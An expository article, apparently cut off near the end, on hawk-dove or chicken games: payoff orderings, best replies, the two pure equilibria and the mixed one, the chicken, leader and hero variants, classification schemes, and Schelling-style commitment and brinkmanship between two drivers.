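# Hawk-dove games: payoff orderings, equilibria and why random mixing leaves one mixed equilibrium

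## Two players, two actions, four payoffs

A hawk-dove game is a model of conflict from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Two players want the same thing, and each either presses the claim (hawk) or gives way (dove). Each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Biologists use the name hawk-dove for contests between animals over food or territory. Political scientists and economists mostly call the game chicken, after the dare in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Researchers who study cooperation prefer the name snowdrift, after a situation in which snow blocks the road between two drivers and each would rather let the other shovel.

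Suppose two market traders reach the same empty pitch at the same moment. Each has regular customers who will bring in 3 that day wherever the stall stands, and the pitch is worth another 12. If one trader insists and the other gives way, the one who insists makes 15 and the other 3. If both give way, they share the pitch and make 9 each. If both insist, they fight, and each is equally likely to win. The winner takes the pitch and ends the day with 15, while the loser suffers damage of 18 and ends with −15, so each trader makes 0 on average from a fight.

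| | Other trader plays hawk | Other trader plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| **Dove** | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the trader who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the trader who chooses the column. Each trader chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. The traders are invented, but the numbers come from a laboratory experiment that paid students according to this table (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011, *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*).

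Though the table has eight entries, four numbers are enough to fill it, because the game is symmetric. Osborne (2002), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, calls a two-player game symmetric if both players have the same actions and a player's payoff depends only on the two actions, not on who is player one. Swapping the two traders therefore leaves the payoffs unchanged. A game in which one person wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ is not symmetric, even though both people have the same two actions. Two players in a symmetric game may well behave differently, because symmetry concerns only the payoffs.

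The four numbers have standard letters:

- T = 15 is the payoff for hawk against dove.
- R = 9 is the payoff for dove against dove.
- S = 3 is the payoff for dove against hawk.
- P = 0 is the payoff for hawk against hawk.

The letters stand for temptation, reward, sucker and punishment. They come from work on the prisoner's dilemma, a related game in which players cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets them out in the same kind of table. Cooperating corresponds to dove and defecting to hawk, and writers on the snowdrift game keep the terms "cooperate" and "defect".

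### Best replies and equilibrium

A best reply is an action that pays at least as well as any other, given what the other player does. Against a dove, a trader gets 15 from playing hawk and 9 from playing dove, so hawk is the best reply. Against a hawk, a trader gets 0 from playing hawk and 3 from playing dove, so dove is the best reply. The advantage of playing hawk against a dove is G = T − R, here 6, and the advantage of playing dove against a hawk is L = S − P, here 3.

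One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Neither action dominates in the traders' game, so each trader's best choice depends on what the other will do. Exchanging the two lowest payoffs, so that S = 0 and P = 3, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Hawk then earns 15 rather than 9 against a dove, and 3 rather than 0 against a hawk. Each player can see that hawk is better from their own payoffs alone, but if both play hawk, they get 3 each instead of the 9 they would get by both playing dove.

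The usual way out of this circle is to look for a pair of strategies in which each player's strategy earns the most it can while the other's stays fixed. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called such a pair an equilibrium point, now usually called a Nash equilibrium. If the row trader plays hawk and the column trader plays dove, the pair is an equilibrium because the row trader would drop from 15 to 9 by switching, and the column trader would drop from 3 to 0. It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that whoever departs from it alone ends up worse off. Two doves are not in equilibrium, since either could go from 9 to 15 by switching to hawk.

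An equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing their action alone. It need not be fair. The outcome with payoffs of 15 and 3 is an equilibrium, while the one with payoffs of 9 and 9 is not, even though the totals are the same. The definition also doesn't explain how two players would arrive at one equilibrium rather than another, which matters a good deal in a game with more than one.

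### Playing at random

So far each trader has simply picked an action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A player may instead leave the choice to chance, say by rolling a die and playing hawk on anything above a two. Nash defined a mixed strategy as a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, that add up to one. With two actions a single number does the job. Let h be the probability that the other player plays hawk. The expected payoff of an action is then the average of what it earns against a hawk and against a dove, with h and 1 − h as the weights:

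- hawk earns (1 − h)T + hP, which is 15 − 15h for the traders;
- dove earns (1 − h)R + hS, which is 9 − 6h for the traders.

| Probability that the other plays hawk | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 9 | Hawk |
| 1/3 | 10 | 7 | Hawk |
| 2/3 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Dove |

Both actions earn less as the other player becomes more aggressive, but hawk falls faster, and somewhere the two lines have to cross.

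If both players randomise, the same averaging runs over all four cells. A player who plays hawk with probability p against one who plays hawk with probability h expects

p(1 − h)T + (1 − p)(1 − h)R + (1 − p)hS + phP.

When both players toss a fair coin, the expected payoff is (15 + 9 + 3 + 0)/4 = 6.75. The formula is right only if they randomise independently, each with a private coin. If they could both see the same coin, they might agree to use it to choose who plays hawk and who plays dove, and they would never both play hawk.

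A mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the two pure actions, so it can never beat the better of the two. A mixture is a best reply only when both actions earn the same, as they do in the table's third row, and then every mixture is a best reply, including the two pure strategies. Oddly, this means a player in a mixed equilibrium has no positive incentive to use the equilibrium probabilities. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries, so a symmetric game must have one in which both players use the same strategy. In both pure equilibria of the traders' game, the players choose different actions, so the shared strategy has to be a mixed one.

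### What the numbers mean, and which changes matter

As long as nobody randomises, only the order of the payoffs matters. Osborne notes that payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 for three outcomes show which outcome a player prefers, but not how strongly. When players randomise, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. If T rises from 15 to 30 and the other payoffs stay the same, the ranking and the best reply to each pure action don't change. But against someone who plays hawk three times in four, the better choice switches from dove, at 4.5 against 3.75, to hawk, at 7.5 against 4.5. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, makes the same point with two versions of the prisoner's dilemma that rank every outcome alike but describe different attitudes to gambles.

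This assumes that people choose between gambles by comparing expected payoffs, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. People can still care about risk, because the payoff of an outcome need not equal the money in it. A trader who dreads fights would give the loser's outcome a payoff far below −15, which would lower P. But Osborne reports that when researchers offer people hypothetical lotteries worth millions, a significant fraction choose in ways that no set of payoffs can account for. Such choices are rare with the modest real stakes that laboratories can afford, and most of game theory keeps the assumption.

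Some changes to the numbers make no difference at all. Everything a player needs for a decision is in the gap between the two expected payoffs:

hawk's advantage = (1 − h)G − hL,

which for the traders is 6(1 − h) − 3h, or 6 − 9h. Add the same constant to all four payoffs and it cancels, because G and L are differences. Multiply all four by the same positive number and the advantage grows or shrinks in proportion, but it never changes sign, so whichever action was better is still better. (A negative multiplier would turn every preference upside down.) The 3 that each trader earns from regular customers is a constant of this kind, and Oprea and colleagues describe its counterpart in their own formula as arbitrary. Without it the payoffs T, R, S and P are 12, 6, 0 and −3. Divide those by 3 and they become 4, 2, 0 and −1. All three versions lead to the same choices against any opponent.

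We can therefore set the best payoff to 1 and the worst to 0 for convenience, which gives the traders' game T = 1, R = 0.6, S = 0.2 and P = 0. This freedom also means that nobody has to compare one player's satisfaction with the other's, since each player considers only their own payoffs. The constant does matter to an onlooker who cares about inequality. The hawk makes five times as much as the dove with regular customers, but without them the hawk makes 12 and the dove makes nothing.

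Results about these games usually assume that the payoffs are generic. In a symmetric game with two actions, this means that T does not equal R and S does not equal P. Only these ties can affect a best reply, because a player always compares two payoffs against the same action by the other player. In the traders' game, G and L are 6 and 3, so each of the four payoffs could be wrong by as much as 1 in either direction without changing either best reply. This tolerance helps anyone applying the model, since nobody knows the exact value of a territory or cost of a fight.

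If P rises from 0 to 3, it equals S. Both actions then earn 3 against a hawk, while hawk still earns more against a dove. Hawk is therefore never worse than dove and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. Two hawks are now an equilibrium, as are the two pairs of one hawk and one dove, though none of the three is strict. If P is 3.01, hawk strictly dominates, and if P is 2.99, dove is again the best reply to hawk. Even a tiny error in measuring the payoffs of a tied game can therefore make it look like one of these other two games.

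### One table, three settings

The payoff table does not specify who is playing. Three settings can have the same payoffs as the traders' table, and the prediction depends on which one applies.

Two particular people may play the game once, as when the two traders meet, decide, and never face the decision again. Each player's expectations of the other must then come from reasoning about the game, or from something outside it such as a custom or a reputation. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a seminar held for Nash's Nobel prize, trace this interpretation to his doctoral dissertation, in which the players are rational, know the whole structure of the game, and play it only once. Nash thought the interpretation strongly idealising.

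A large population may play the game repeatedly, with partners who meet at random. Osborne's examples are pedestrians who approach each other on a pavement and drivers who reach a crossing at the same time. Nobody is assigned the role of player one or player two. Here h is the share of hawks in the population rather than a guess about one person's intentions, and each member can learn it from experience without understanding the game. Biologists usually have this setting in mind, but with inheritance instead of learning.

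The players may also come from two separate groups, as when buyers deal only with sellers. Nash's dissertation includes an interpretation of this kind, which he called mass action. Each position in the game has its own population, and participants learn from experience which actions bring higher payoffs, without needing complex reasoning. Each player's best reply depends on the share of hawks in the other group, and each group can settle into its own habits.

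Oprea and colleagues call the last two arrangements one-population and two-population matching. The distinction would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because hawk is the better action against any opponent. In a hawk-dove game, the better action depends on how often opponents play hawk, so it matters which population they come from. When more people in a single population switch to hawk, everyone meets more hawks, including those who switched. If buyers switch to hawk in the two-population case, the sellers meet more hawks, but the buyers' own opposition changes only when the sellers respond.

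## Which payoff orderings qualify, and the three equilibria they share

### Three kinds of best reply

Many payoff tables besides the traders' make the opposite action the best reply, and two comparisons are enough to find them all. A player who faces a dove compares T with R, and one who faces a hawk compares S with P. The best reply to each action therefore depends only on the signs of G = T − R and L = S − P. Leaving ties aside, there are four combinations:

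| | L is positive | L is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **G is positive** | Do the opposite | Always hawk |
| **G is negative** | Always dove | Do the same |

But hawk and dove are only labels. If we swap them, T changes places with S and R with P, so G changes places with L. "Always hawk" and "always dove" turn into each other, so they form a single class, the games with a dominant action. If both G and L are negative, the players want to match, as when two people choose which side of the road to drive on, and the game is a coordination game. If both are positive, it is an anti-coordination game, and swapping the labels doesn't change that.

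Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, apply the same comparisons to games that need not be symmetric. Each player then has their own G and L, which gives sixteen combinations of signs. In some of these games, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Matching pennies is the standard example. Such games can't be symmetric, because in a symmetric game both players have the same G and L. Pangallo and colleagues also note that anti-coordination games have no standard name in the literature.

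Four different payoffs can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. T is above R in half of them, and S is above P in half of those, so each cell of the table above holds six orders. Swapping the action labels pairs each order with a different one, which leaves twelve distinct games. Six have a dominant action, three are coordination games and three are anti-coordination games. If the two players may rank the outcomes differently, Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) count 24 × 24 = 576 tables in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*. These reduce to 144 games when tables that differ only in their action labels count as the same, and to 78 when the players may also change places. The twelve symmetric games are among those 78.

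### Chicken, leader and hero

In an anti-coordination game the highest payoff must be T or S, because T beats R and S beats P. Let us choose the labels so that T is higher than S, which means that when the players choose differently, the hawk does better. T is then at the top and S is above P. Only the position of R remains open, and it has three possible places:

- chicken: T > R > S > P
- leader: T > S > R > P
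- hero: T > S > P > R

The traders' game is chicken, since two traders who both give way can share the pitch and make 9 each. Suppose instead that when both give way, a third trader takes the pitch and some of their regular customers. If that leaves them with 2 each, R is below S and the game is leader. If it leaves them with −1 each, even a fight would have been better on average, and the game is hero.

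Fort and Sicardi (2006), in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 × 2 Spatial Games*, illustrate leader with two drivers waiting on opposite sides to enter a crowded one-way road. When a small gap opens in the traffic, both drivers do better if one of them goes than if both wait for a gap big enough for two, though the one who goes gains more. They write the hero ordering as S > T > R > P, as many authors do. This is the same game as T > S > P > R with the strategy labels swapped.

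In *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, Rapoport (1967) explained the names by asking what might tempt a player away from the outcome in which both play safe. Playing safe means picking the action whose worst payoff is higher, a rule known as maximin. In chicken and leader the safe action is dove, because a hawk risks the lowest payoff of all. In hero, with the labels used here, it is hawk. In chicken, a player who alone switches away from the safe action gains and the other loses, so Rapoport calls the switcher an exploiter. In leader both gain, but the switcher gains more. In hero both gain, but the switcher gains less, as when a trader who steps out of a fight makes 3 instead of 0 and the other makes 15. In all three games, if both players switch at once, both end up worse off than if they had played safe.

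Authors disagree about how many of the three belong together. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) uses the wide definition, which requires two inequalities for each player. In a symmetric game, these amount to G > 0 and L > 0. The paper calls such a game hawk-dove, snowdrift or chicken. Most people who write about those games, including Fort and Sicardi, mean the narrower chicken ordering.

The wide definition is the right one for finding equilibria, since these depend only on best replies, but the narrow one matters when we ask what a player would like the other to do. A hawk prefers to meet a dove in all three games, because T is higher than P. A dove prefers to meet another dove only in chicken, where R is higher than S. In leader and hero, S is higher than R, so a trader who has already decided to give way hopes the other will take the pitch.

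### Two pure equilibria and a mixed one

As in the traders' game, (H, D) and (D, H) are strict equilibria, because the hawk would lose G by switching and the dove would lose L. No other pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since either player could gain G by switching if both played dove, or L if both played hawk.

A player randomises in equilibrium only if both actions earn the same. Hawk's advantage, (1 − h)G − hL, must then be zero, where h is the probability that the other player plays hawk. This gives

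h* = G/(G + L).

Since G and L are both positive, h* lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the other player must be randomising too. The same argument applied to that player shows that the first player also plays hawk with probability h*, so there is exactly one mixed equilibrium. For the traders, h* = 6/(6 + 3) = 2/3.

The odds of playing hawk rather than dove are G to L. Hawk becomes more likely as the gain from exploiting a dove grows, and less likely as fights become more damaging. Both traders play hawk in 4/9 of encounters, only one does in another 4/9, and both play dove in the remaining 1/9.

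To find what a player earns at the mixed equilibrium, we can put h* into the expected payoff of either action. Using dove,

(1 − h*)R + h*S = (LR + GS)/(G + L) = (TS − RP)/(T + S − R − P).

For the traders this is 45/9 = 5, the figure at which the two actions drew level in the earlier table of expected payoffs.

A diagram shows that there are no other equilibria. It is a square with the column player's probability of hawk on the horizontal axis and the row player's on the vertical axis. The row player's best reply starts along the top edge, because hawk is best when the column player's probability of hawk is below h*. At h* every mixture is a best reply, so the line drops straight to the bottom edge, which it then follows to the right. The column player's best reply is the mirror image across the diagonal that rises from the bottom left. It climbs the right edge to the height h*, crosses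 to the left edge and climbs to the top. The two lines meet only at the top left corner, the bottom right corner and the point where both probabilities are h*. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when it lies on both lines, so there are only three equilibria.

In a coordination game, the row player's line runs along the bottom and then along the top, and the two pure equilibria are in the other two corners. If a player has a dominant action, that player's line stays on one edge, and the two lines meet only once. Peter Borm used such lines in 1987 to classify all games with two players and two actions, symmetric or not. *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) reviews his work. Each player's line has one of four basic shapes, but when there are ties, the two shapes don't always determine what the set of equilibria looks like. Borm therefore also used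 four numbers calculated from the payoffs, and arrived at fifteen classes. Marris and colleagues later reached the same fifteen by a different method.

### Who prefers which equilibrium

The chicken, leader and hero games have the same three equilibria, but players rank them differently in each game. The payoff at the mixed equilibrium, m, equals (1 − h*)R + h*S. Both weights are positive, so m lies strictly between R and S.

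In chicken this means that S < m < R. The player who yields in a pure equilibrium gets less than at the mixed one, and the player who doesn't yield gets more. Anyone who expects to end up as the dove would rather have both players randomise. In leader and hero R is below S, so m is below S as well, and T is higher still. Both players then prefer either pure equilibrium to the mixed one, even if they disagree about which of them should be the hawk. Changing R in the traders' table, with T = 15, S = 3 and P = 0 throughout, gives an example of each:

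| Game | R | h* | Mixed equilibrium pays | Pure equilibria pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 9 | 2/3 | 5 | 15 and 3 |
| Leader | 2 | 13/16 | about 2.81 | 15 and 3 |
| Hero | −1 | 16/19 | about 2.37 | 15 and 3 |

The same average also means that more damaging fights can raise both players' payoffs. Suppose P falls from 0 to −3 in the traders' original game. L doubles to 6, h* falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and each trader's expected payoff at the mixed equilibrium rises from 5 to 6. Each fight does more damage, but there are so many fewer fights that both traders do better on average. In the leader version, the same change lowers the payoff from about 2.81 to 2.68, because fewer hawks also means more encounters in which nobody takes the pitch.

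It would be natural to suppose that the mixed equilibrium is always wasteful, since the players sometimes fight. To compare it with the pure equilibria on equal terms, imagine that a fair coin decides in advance who will be the hawk. Each player then expects (T + S)/2. In the traders' game this is 9, against 5 from independent mixing. But take a chicken game with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. Here G = 1 and L = 2, so h* = 1/3, and the mixed equilibrium pays 14/3, or about 4.67, while the average of the pure payoffs is only 4.5. Two hawks meet in just one encounter in nine. Two doves meet in four out of nine, and they make 12 between them, compared with 9 for a hawk and a dove. (If the players can act on a shared signal, they can do better still.)

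This can't happen when T + S = 2R, that is, when a hawk and a dove together earn as much as two doves. The average of the pure payoffs is then R. Since T is above R, S must be below it, and m, which lies between S and R, is also below R. The same argument covers every chicken game in which T + S is greater than 2R. In leader and hero, m is below both pure payoffs, so it is below their average.

That leaves chicken games in which two doves make more than a hawk and a dove, and not all of those qualify. Let A = (T + S)/2. Rearranging the formula for m shows that the mixed equilibrium pays more than A exactly when

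(R − A)(A − P) > ((T − S)/2)².

With payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, the left side is 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75 and the right side is 6.25, so the condition holds narrowly. Mutual dove has to give a clearly higher payoff than the average at a pure equilibrium, where the hawk's payoff can't exceed the dove's by too much.

### What best replies leave out

Classifying games by their best replies puts chicken, leader and hero in the same group. Other classifications split this group, but they differ in which other features of the payoffs they use.

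Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the best known of these taxonomies in 1966. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), by researchers at the University of Haifa, sets out its rules. Rapoport and Guyer give each game a "natural outcome". Players choose a dominant action if they have one, and a player without one chooses the best reply to a partner who does. If neither player has a dominant action but only one outcome is efficient, meaning that no other is better for both, that outcome is the natural one. Otherwise both play safe. The taxonomy then classifies games by whether the natural outcome is an equilibrium and whether a dissatisfied player could upset it by moving or threatening to move. Chicken falls into the category "two equilibria without equilibrium outcome", because its natural outcome is for both players to choose dove, which is not an equilibrium.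 The same rules put leader and hero in that category, so the taxonomy highlights the attraction of the safe outcome but does not separate the three games.

Rapoport's question about who gains from moving separates leader from hero, and the difference seems to matter to people in experiments. Böörs and colleagues report that players in experiments by Rapoport and his co-workers chose the safe action much more often in hero than in leader. The mixed equilibrium predicts a difference in the same direction. If the payoffs are the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, players at that equilibrium choose the safe action half the time in leader and three quarters of the time in hero. Players may also be reluctant to be the hero, but the result doesn't show that they care about anything beyond their own payoffs.

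Rapoport thought only four of the twelve symmetric games were worth attention: the three anti-coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma. He called the other eight trivial because both players like the same outcome best, but this is true of only six, those where R or P is the highest payoff. In the remaining two, each player has a dominant action, but the two players have different favourite outcomes.

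David Robinson and David Goforth instead arranged games by closeness. As Böörs and colleagues explain, two games are neighbours if swapping two payoffs of adjacent rank for one player turns one game into the other. Making the same swap for both players keeps a symmetric game symmetric. Swapping R and S turns chicken into leader, and swapping R and P turns leader into hero. Neither swap changes any best reply, but swapping S and P in chicken does, and it produces the prisoner's dilemma. Robinson and Goforth grouped games first by swaps among the lower payoffs, reasoning that these probably affect play less than swaps at the top. The step from chicken to the prisoner's dilemma fits that assumption poorly, because it swaps only the two lowest payoffs but removes both of chicken's pure equilibria.

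*A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games* (Huertas-Rosero, 2003) maps games using, in addition, the effect of each player's action on the other. Huertas-Rosero subtracts the average from the four payoffs and rescales them, so that every symmetric game becomes a point on a sphere and the share of any class is an area. Anti-coordination games cover a quarter of the sphere, which agrees with the count of orderings. He then identifies the outcomes where each player's action gives the other as much as possible. In chicken this is true only when both play dove, while in leader and hero it is true of both pure equilibria. Chicken covers a twelfth of the sphere and the other two games together cover a sixth. Böörs and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that this second test has much to do with how people play. Their doubt is reasonable for a single encounter between self-interested players,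 since neither gains anything by helping the other. However, the test does separate chicken, where a dove does better against another dove, from leader and hero, where a dove does better against a hawk.

All these divisions can be made from the order of the payoffs alone. Böörs and colleagues also use the payoffs' sizes. They split each table into a shared part, in which both players receive the same amount, and a conflict part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When the traders choose differently, the shared part gives each of them 9, and the conflict part takes 6 from the dove and gives it to the hawk. Against a dove, switching to hawk leaves the shared part at 9 and gains 6 from the conflict part, which is G. Against a hawk, switching loses the shared 9 but saves the 6 that the dove was giving up, for a net loss of 3, which is L. Böörs and colleagues draw boundaries wherever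 one of these incentives changes direction or becomes stronger than another. The boundaries produce 24 regions, four of which are anti-coordination games: leader, hero and two versions of chicken.

The two versions of chicken differ in whether T + S is more or less than 2R. Böörs and colleagues cite a 1966 argument that only games with T + S below 2R are chicken proper, because when T + S is above 2R, two players who meet repeatedly can do better by taking turns at hawk than by both playing dove. Huertas-Rosero divides chicken in the same place. He describes the test as a comparison with the mixed equilibrium, but his examples fit only if he means the average of the two pure equilibria. The traders' game is on the border, since 15 + 3 = 2 × 9.

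*How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) argues that ranking payoffs has hidden this distinction from researchers. When the payoffs in chicken are written as the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, T + S always equals 2R, so researchers can't tell from the ranks whether taking turns is worthwhile. In the game with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, each player earns 6 a round if both always play dove, and an average of 4.5 if they take turns. If R is lowered from 6 to 4, taking turns becomes better, though the order of the payoffs stays the same.

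Their evidence comes from one of the two games that Rapoport called trivial even though the players prefer different outcomes. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. If both took the freeway, each scored 0. If they split up, the freeway driver scored 300 and the other lost 100. The freeway is a dominant choice in any single round, but taking turns earns each player an average of 100 per round. In a representative session of 300 rounds, the pair settled into regular turns after about 220. The delay suggests that people don't find this arrangement easily, but nobody would have predicted it from best replies in a single round.

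The Haifa researchers add something that isn't in the payoffs: how similar a player believes the other to be. Let p be the probability, in a player's own estimate, that the other will make the same choice. Dove is then worth pR + (1 − p)S and hawk is worth pP + (1 − p)T, and the two are equal at

p* = (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

For the traders p* is 4/7, and a player who thinks the other more similar than that should choose dove. In the leader version, with R = 2, the threshold rises to 6/7. In the hero version it would have to be 12/11, which is impossible, so hero is the only one of the three games in which the theory recommends hawk whatever the player believes. Oddly, the theory also implies that in leader two players who think themselves very alike both choose dove and make 2 each, while a pair in which only one thinks so makes 3 and 15. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties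 with Social Perspectives*, laboratory experiments have found this advantage of unequal perceptions.

The rule replaces best replies rather than refining them. A best reply takes the other player's behaviour as fixed, whereas p links that behaviour to the player's own choice. If the other player independently plays hawk with probability h, the chance of a match is h for someone who plays hawk and 1 − h for someone who plays dove. A single value of p fits both only when h is one half. The theory may well describe how people reason about strangers who resemble them, but it can't be used to find equilibria when the players choose independently.

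## Two drivers on a collision course: choosing among three equilibria

Chicken became a standard picture of conflict during the Cold War. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) compared it with brinkmanship, the practice of pushing a dispute to the edge of war so that the other side gives way. He thought the governments of both East and West had adopted brinkmanship. In his account of chicken, two fast cars drive towards each other on a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. Whoever swerves first becomes "an object of contempt", and if neither swerves, both may die. Russell thought statesmen might play this game a few times unharmed, but that sooner or later losing face would seem worse to them than nuclear war. S would then be lower than P, which turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

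Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. Psychologists soon used the name chicken for a payoff table. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues reported an experiment on a prisoner's dilemma and explained in a footnote that lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to −25 would turn their illustrative table into chicken. They also identified the game in an experiment that Lutzker had published in 1960 as chicken. Rapoport and Chammah (1966) later devoted an article to the game, *The Game of Chicken*.

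Suppose two drivers, Anna and Ben, play once, and that the traders' payoffs apply to them. Driving on is hawk and swerving is dove. A driver gets 15 for driving on while the other swerves, 9 if both swerve, 3 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver gets 15 and the other 3, and a mixed one, in which each drives on with probability 2/3 and expects 5. (These payoffs suit a scrape better than a fatal collision. With T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −1000, h* is one in a thousand, and drivers at the mixed equilibrium would crash once in a million games.)

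### Why reasoning alone does not settle it

Anna should swerve if she expects Ben to drive on, and he should drive on if he expects her to swerve. But each has to guess what the other expects, and Schelling observes that in bargaining of this kind the guesses never settle. In an equilibrium, they would be consistent. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asks why players should expect each other to play an equilibrium. Anna's part in one makes sense only if Ben plays his, which makes sense only if Anna plays hers. He thinks many people will find this argument "hardly compelling", and it is more puzzling still when there are several equilibria.

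Comparing payoffs doesn't help, since moving from any of the three equilibria to any other makes somebody worse off.

Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium, called refinements, to rule out equilibria that depend on implausible behaviour. Under Reinhard Selten's 1975 refinement, an equilibrium must survive small mistakes. Suppose Ben means to swerve but drives on by accident one time in a hundred. Anna should still drive on, because that is her best reply whenever the chance of meeting a hawk is below 2/3. If Anna means to drive on but swerves one time in a hundred, Ben should still swerve. By symmetry, both pure equilibria pass. The mixed equilibrium also passes, because both drivers already use both actions and rare mistakes introduce no new ones.

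Roger Myerson's 1978 refinement, which assumes that worse mistakes are much rarer than milder ones, also keeps all three equilibria. Refinements designed for games with several stages don't exclude any of them either, because both players move at once. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet's persistent equilibrium, from 1984, excludes the mixed equilibrium but keeps both pure ones.

No test based only on the payoffs could distinguish between those two. Swapping the drivers turns (H, D) into (D, H) and leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument for one applies equally to the other. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance test, for example, multiplies the losses the two players would suffer by deviating, which gives 6 × 3 for one pure equilibrium and 3 × 6 for the other.

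### Strict or symmetric

If Anna and Ben come to expect (H, D), they have good reason to stay there, because the equilibrium is strict. Their expectations needn't be exact. Anna is right to drive on as long as she thinks the chance that Ben will drive on is below 2/3, and Ben is right to swerve as long as he thinks the chance that Anna will drive on is above 2/3. The mixed equilibrium has no such margin for error. If Anna thinks Ben will drive on with probability 0.66, she should drive on rather than randomize, and if she thinks the probability is 0.67, she should swerve.

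The case for the mixed equilibrium is that it treats identical players alike. A complete theory of rational play based only on the payoffs must give both drivers the same advice. Suppose both know the theory. If the advice is to drive on, each will want to swerve, and if it is to swerve, each will want to drive on. The only advice that neither has a reason to abandon is to drive on with probability 2/3.

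If both drivers follow that advice, they crash in four games out of nine. The advice is also risky for a driver who doubts that the other will follow it. If Ben drives on, Anna earns 1 on average by mixing, whereas swerving guarantees her at least 3.

The assumption that the players are identical is also questionable. Even if their payoffs are the same, two particular people differ in their cars, reputations and names, and a custom about who gives way can use such a difference. Schelling titled one of his appendices "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory". Symmetry seems a weak reason to expect the mixed equilibrium when two people can recognise each other, though a much stronger one when nothing distinguishes them.

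### Giving up the power to swerve

Anna can change the choice Ben faces instead of guessing what he expects. Schelling argues that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly giving up some freedom. In his road example, a driver speeds up so much that he can't stop, and the other driver, who realises this, has to yield.

Suppose Anna locks her steering while Ben watches, so she can no longer swerve. Ben gets 0 if he drives on and 3 if he swerves, so he swerves and Anna gets 15. Losing the option to swerve helps Anna because it changes what Ben does, whereas losing an option can't help someone whose decision affects nobody else's behaviour.

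Anna can't make Ben swerve just by announcing that she will drive on. Ben knows that if he drove on anyway, she would rather swerve for 3 than crash for 0. A commitment also fails if the other side learns of it too late. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the attack comes before the Soviets have announced the machine.

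Anna could also keep her steering and change her own payoffs. Suppose she signs a contract to forfeit 4 to a third person if she swerves. Swerving now gives her 5 against a dove and −1 against a hawk, while driving on still gives her 15 and 0, so hawk is now her dominant action. If Ben knows about the contract, he swerves, and Anna never pays the forfeit. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and who bets $5,000 with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. But he notes that the seller may offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

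A commitment can work even if the other driver isn't sure of it. Suppose Ben thinks Anna's steering may have jammed, but that she will swerve if it hasn't. He should swerve if he puts the chance of a jam above h*, which is 2/3 with these payoffs but only 1/1000 when the loss from a crash is 1000. A smaller risk is therefore enough to make the other driver yield when the crash would be worse. Brinkmanship relies on this kind of risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with both sides practising brinkmanship.

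### When both drivers commit

If Anna and Ben lock their steering at the same moment, they crash. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives, so two letters may cross in the post and bind their writers to incompatible positions. Threatening someone who can't change course only makes the disaster certain. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had a similar fear, according to a July 1965 review of his book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books. Governments might learn only after peace had failed that they could not all "stand firm on incompatible positions".

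The decision whether to commit is itself a game. Suppose the drivers must make it simultaneously, and that if neither commits they play the mixed equilibrium of the original game, worth 5 to each:

| | Other driver commits | Other driver stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| **Stay flexible** | 3, 15 | 5, 5 |

This game is also chicken, with committing as the hawk strategy. G is 10 and L is 3, so at the mixed equilibrium each driver commits with probability 10/13. Each driver's expected payoff is 45/13, or about 3.5, and the chance of a crash rises from 44 to 62 per cent, so both would be better off if their steering couldn't lock.

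Commitment therefore selects an equilibrium only if one driver can commit first, or if only one can commit at all. Even being unable to receive messages can be an advantage. If Ben can't learn what Anna has done, and Anna knows this, she can't deter him by committing first.

### Why randomise at the right odds?

The mixed equilibrium also faces an objection that doesn't depend on comparing it with the other two. If Ben drives on with probability 2/3, Anna does equally well whatever she does, so she has no reason to choose the same odds. Choosing them would only keep Ben indifferent, which she has no interest in doing.

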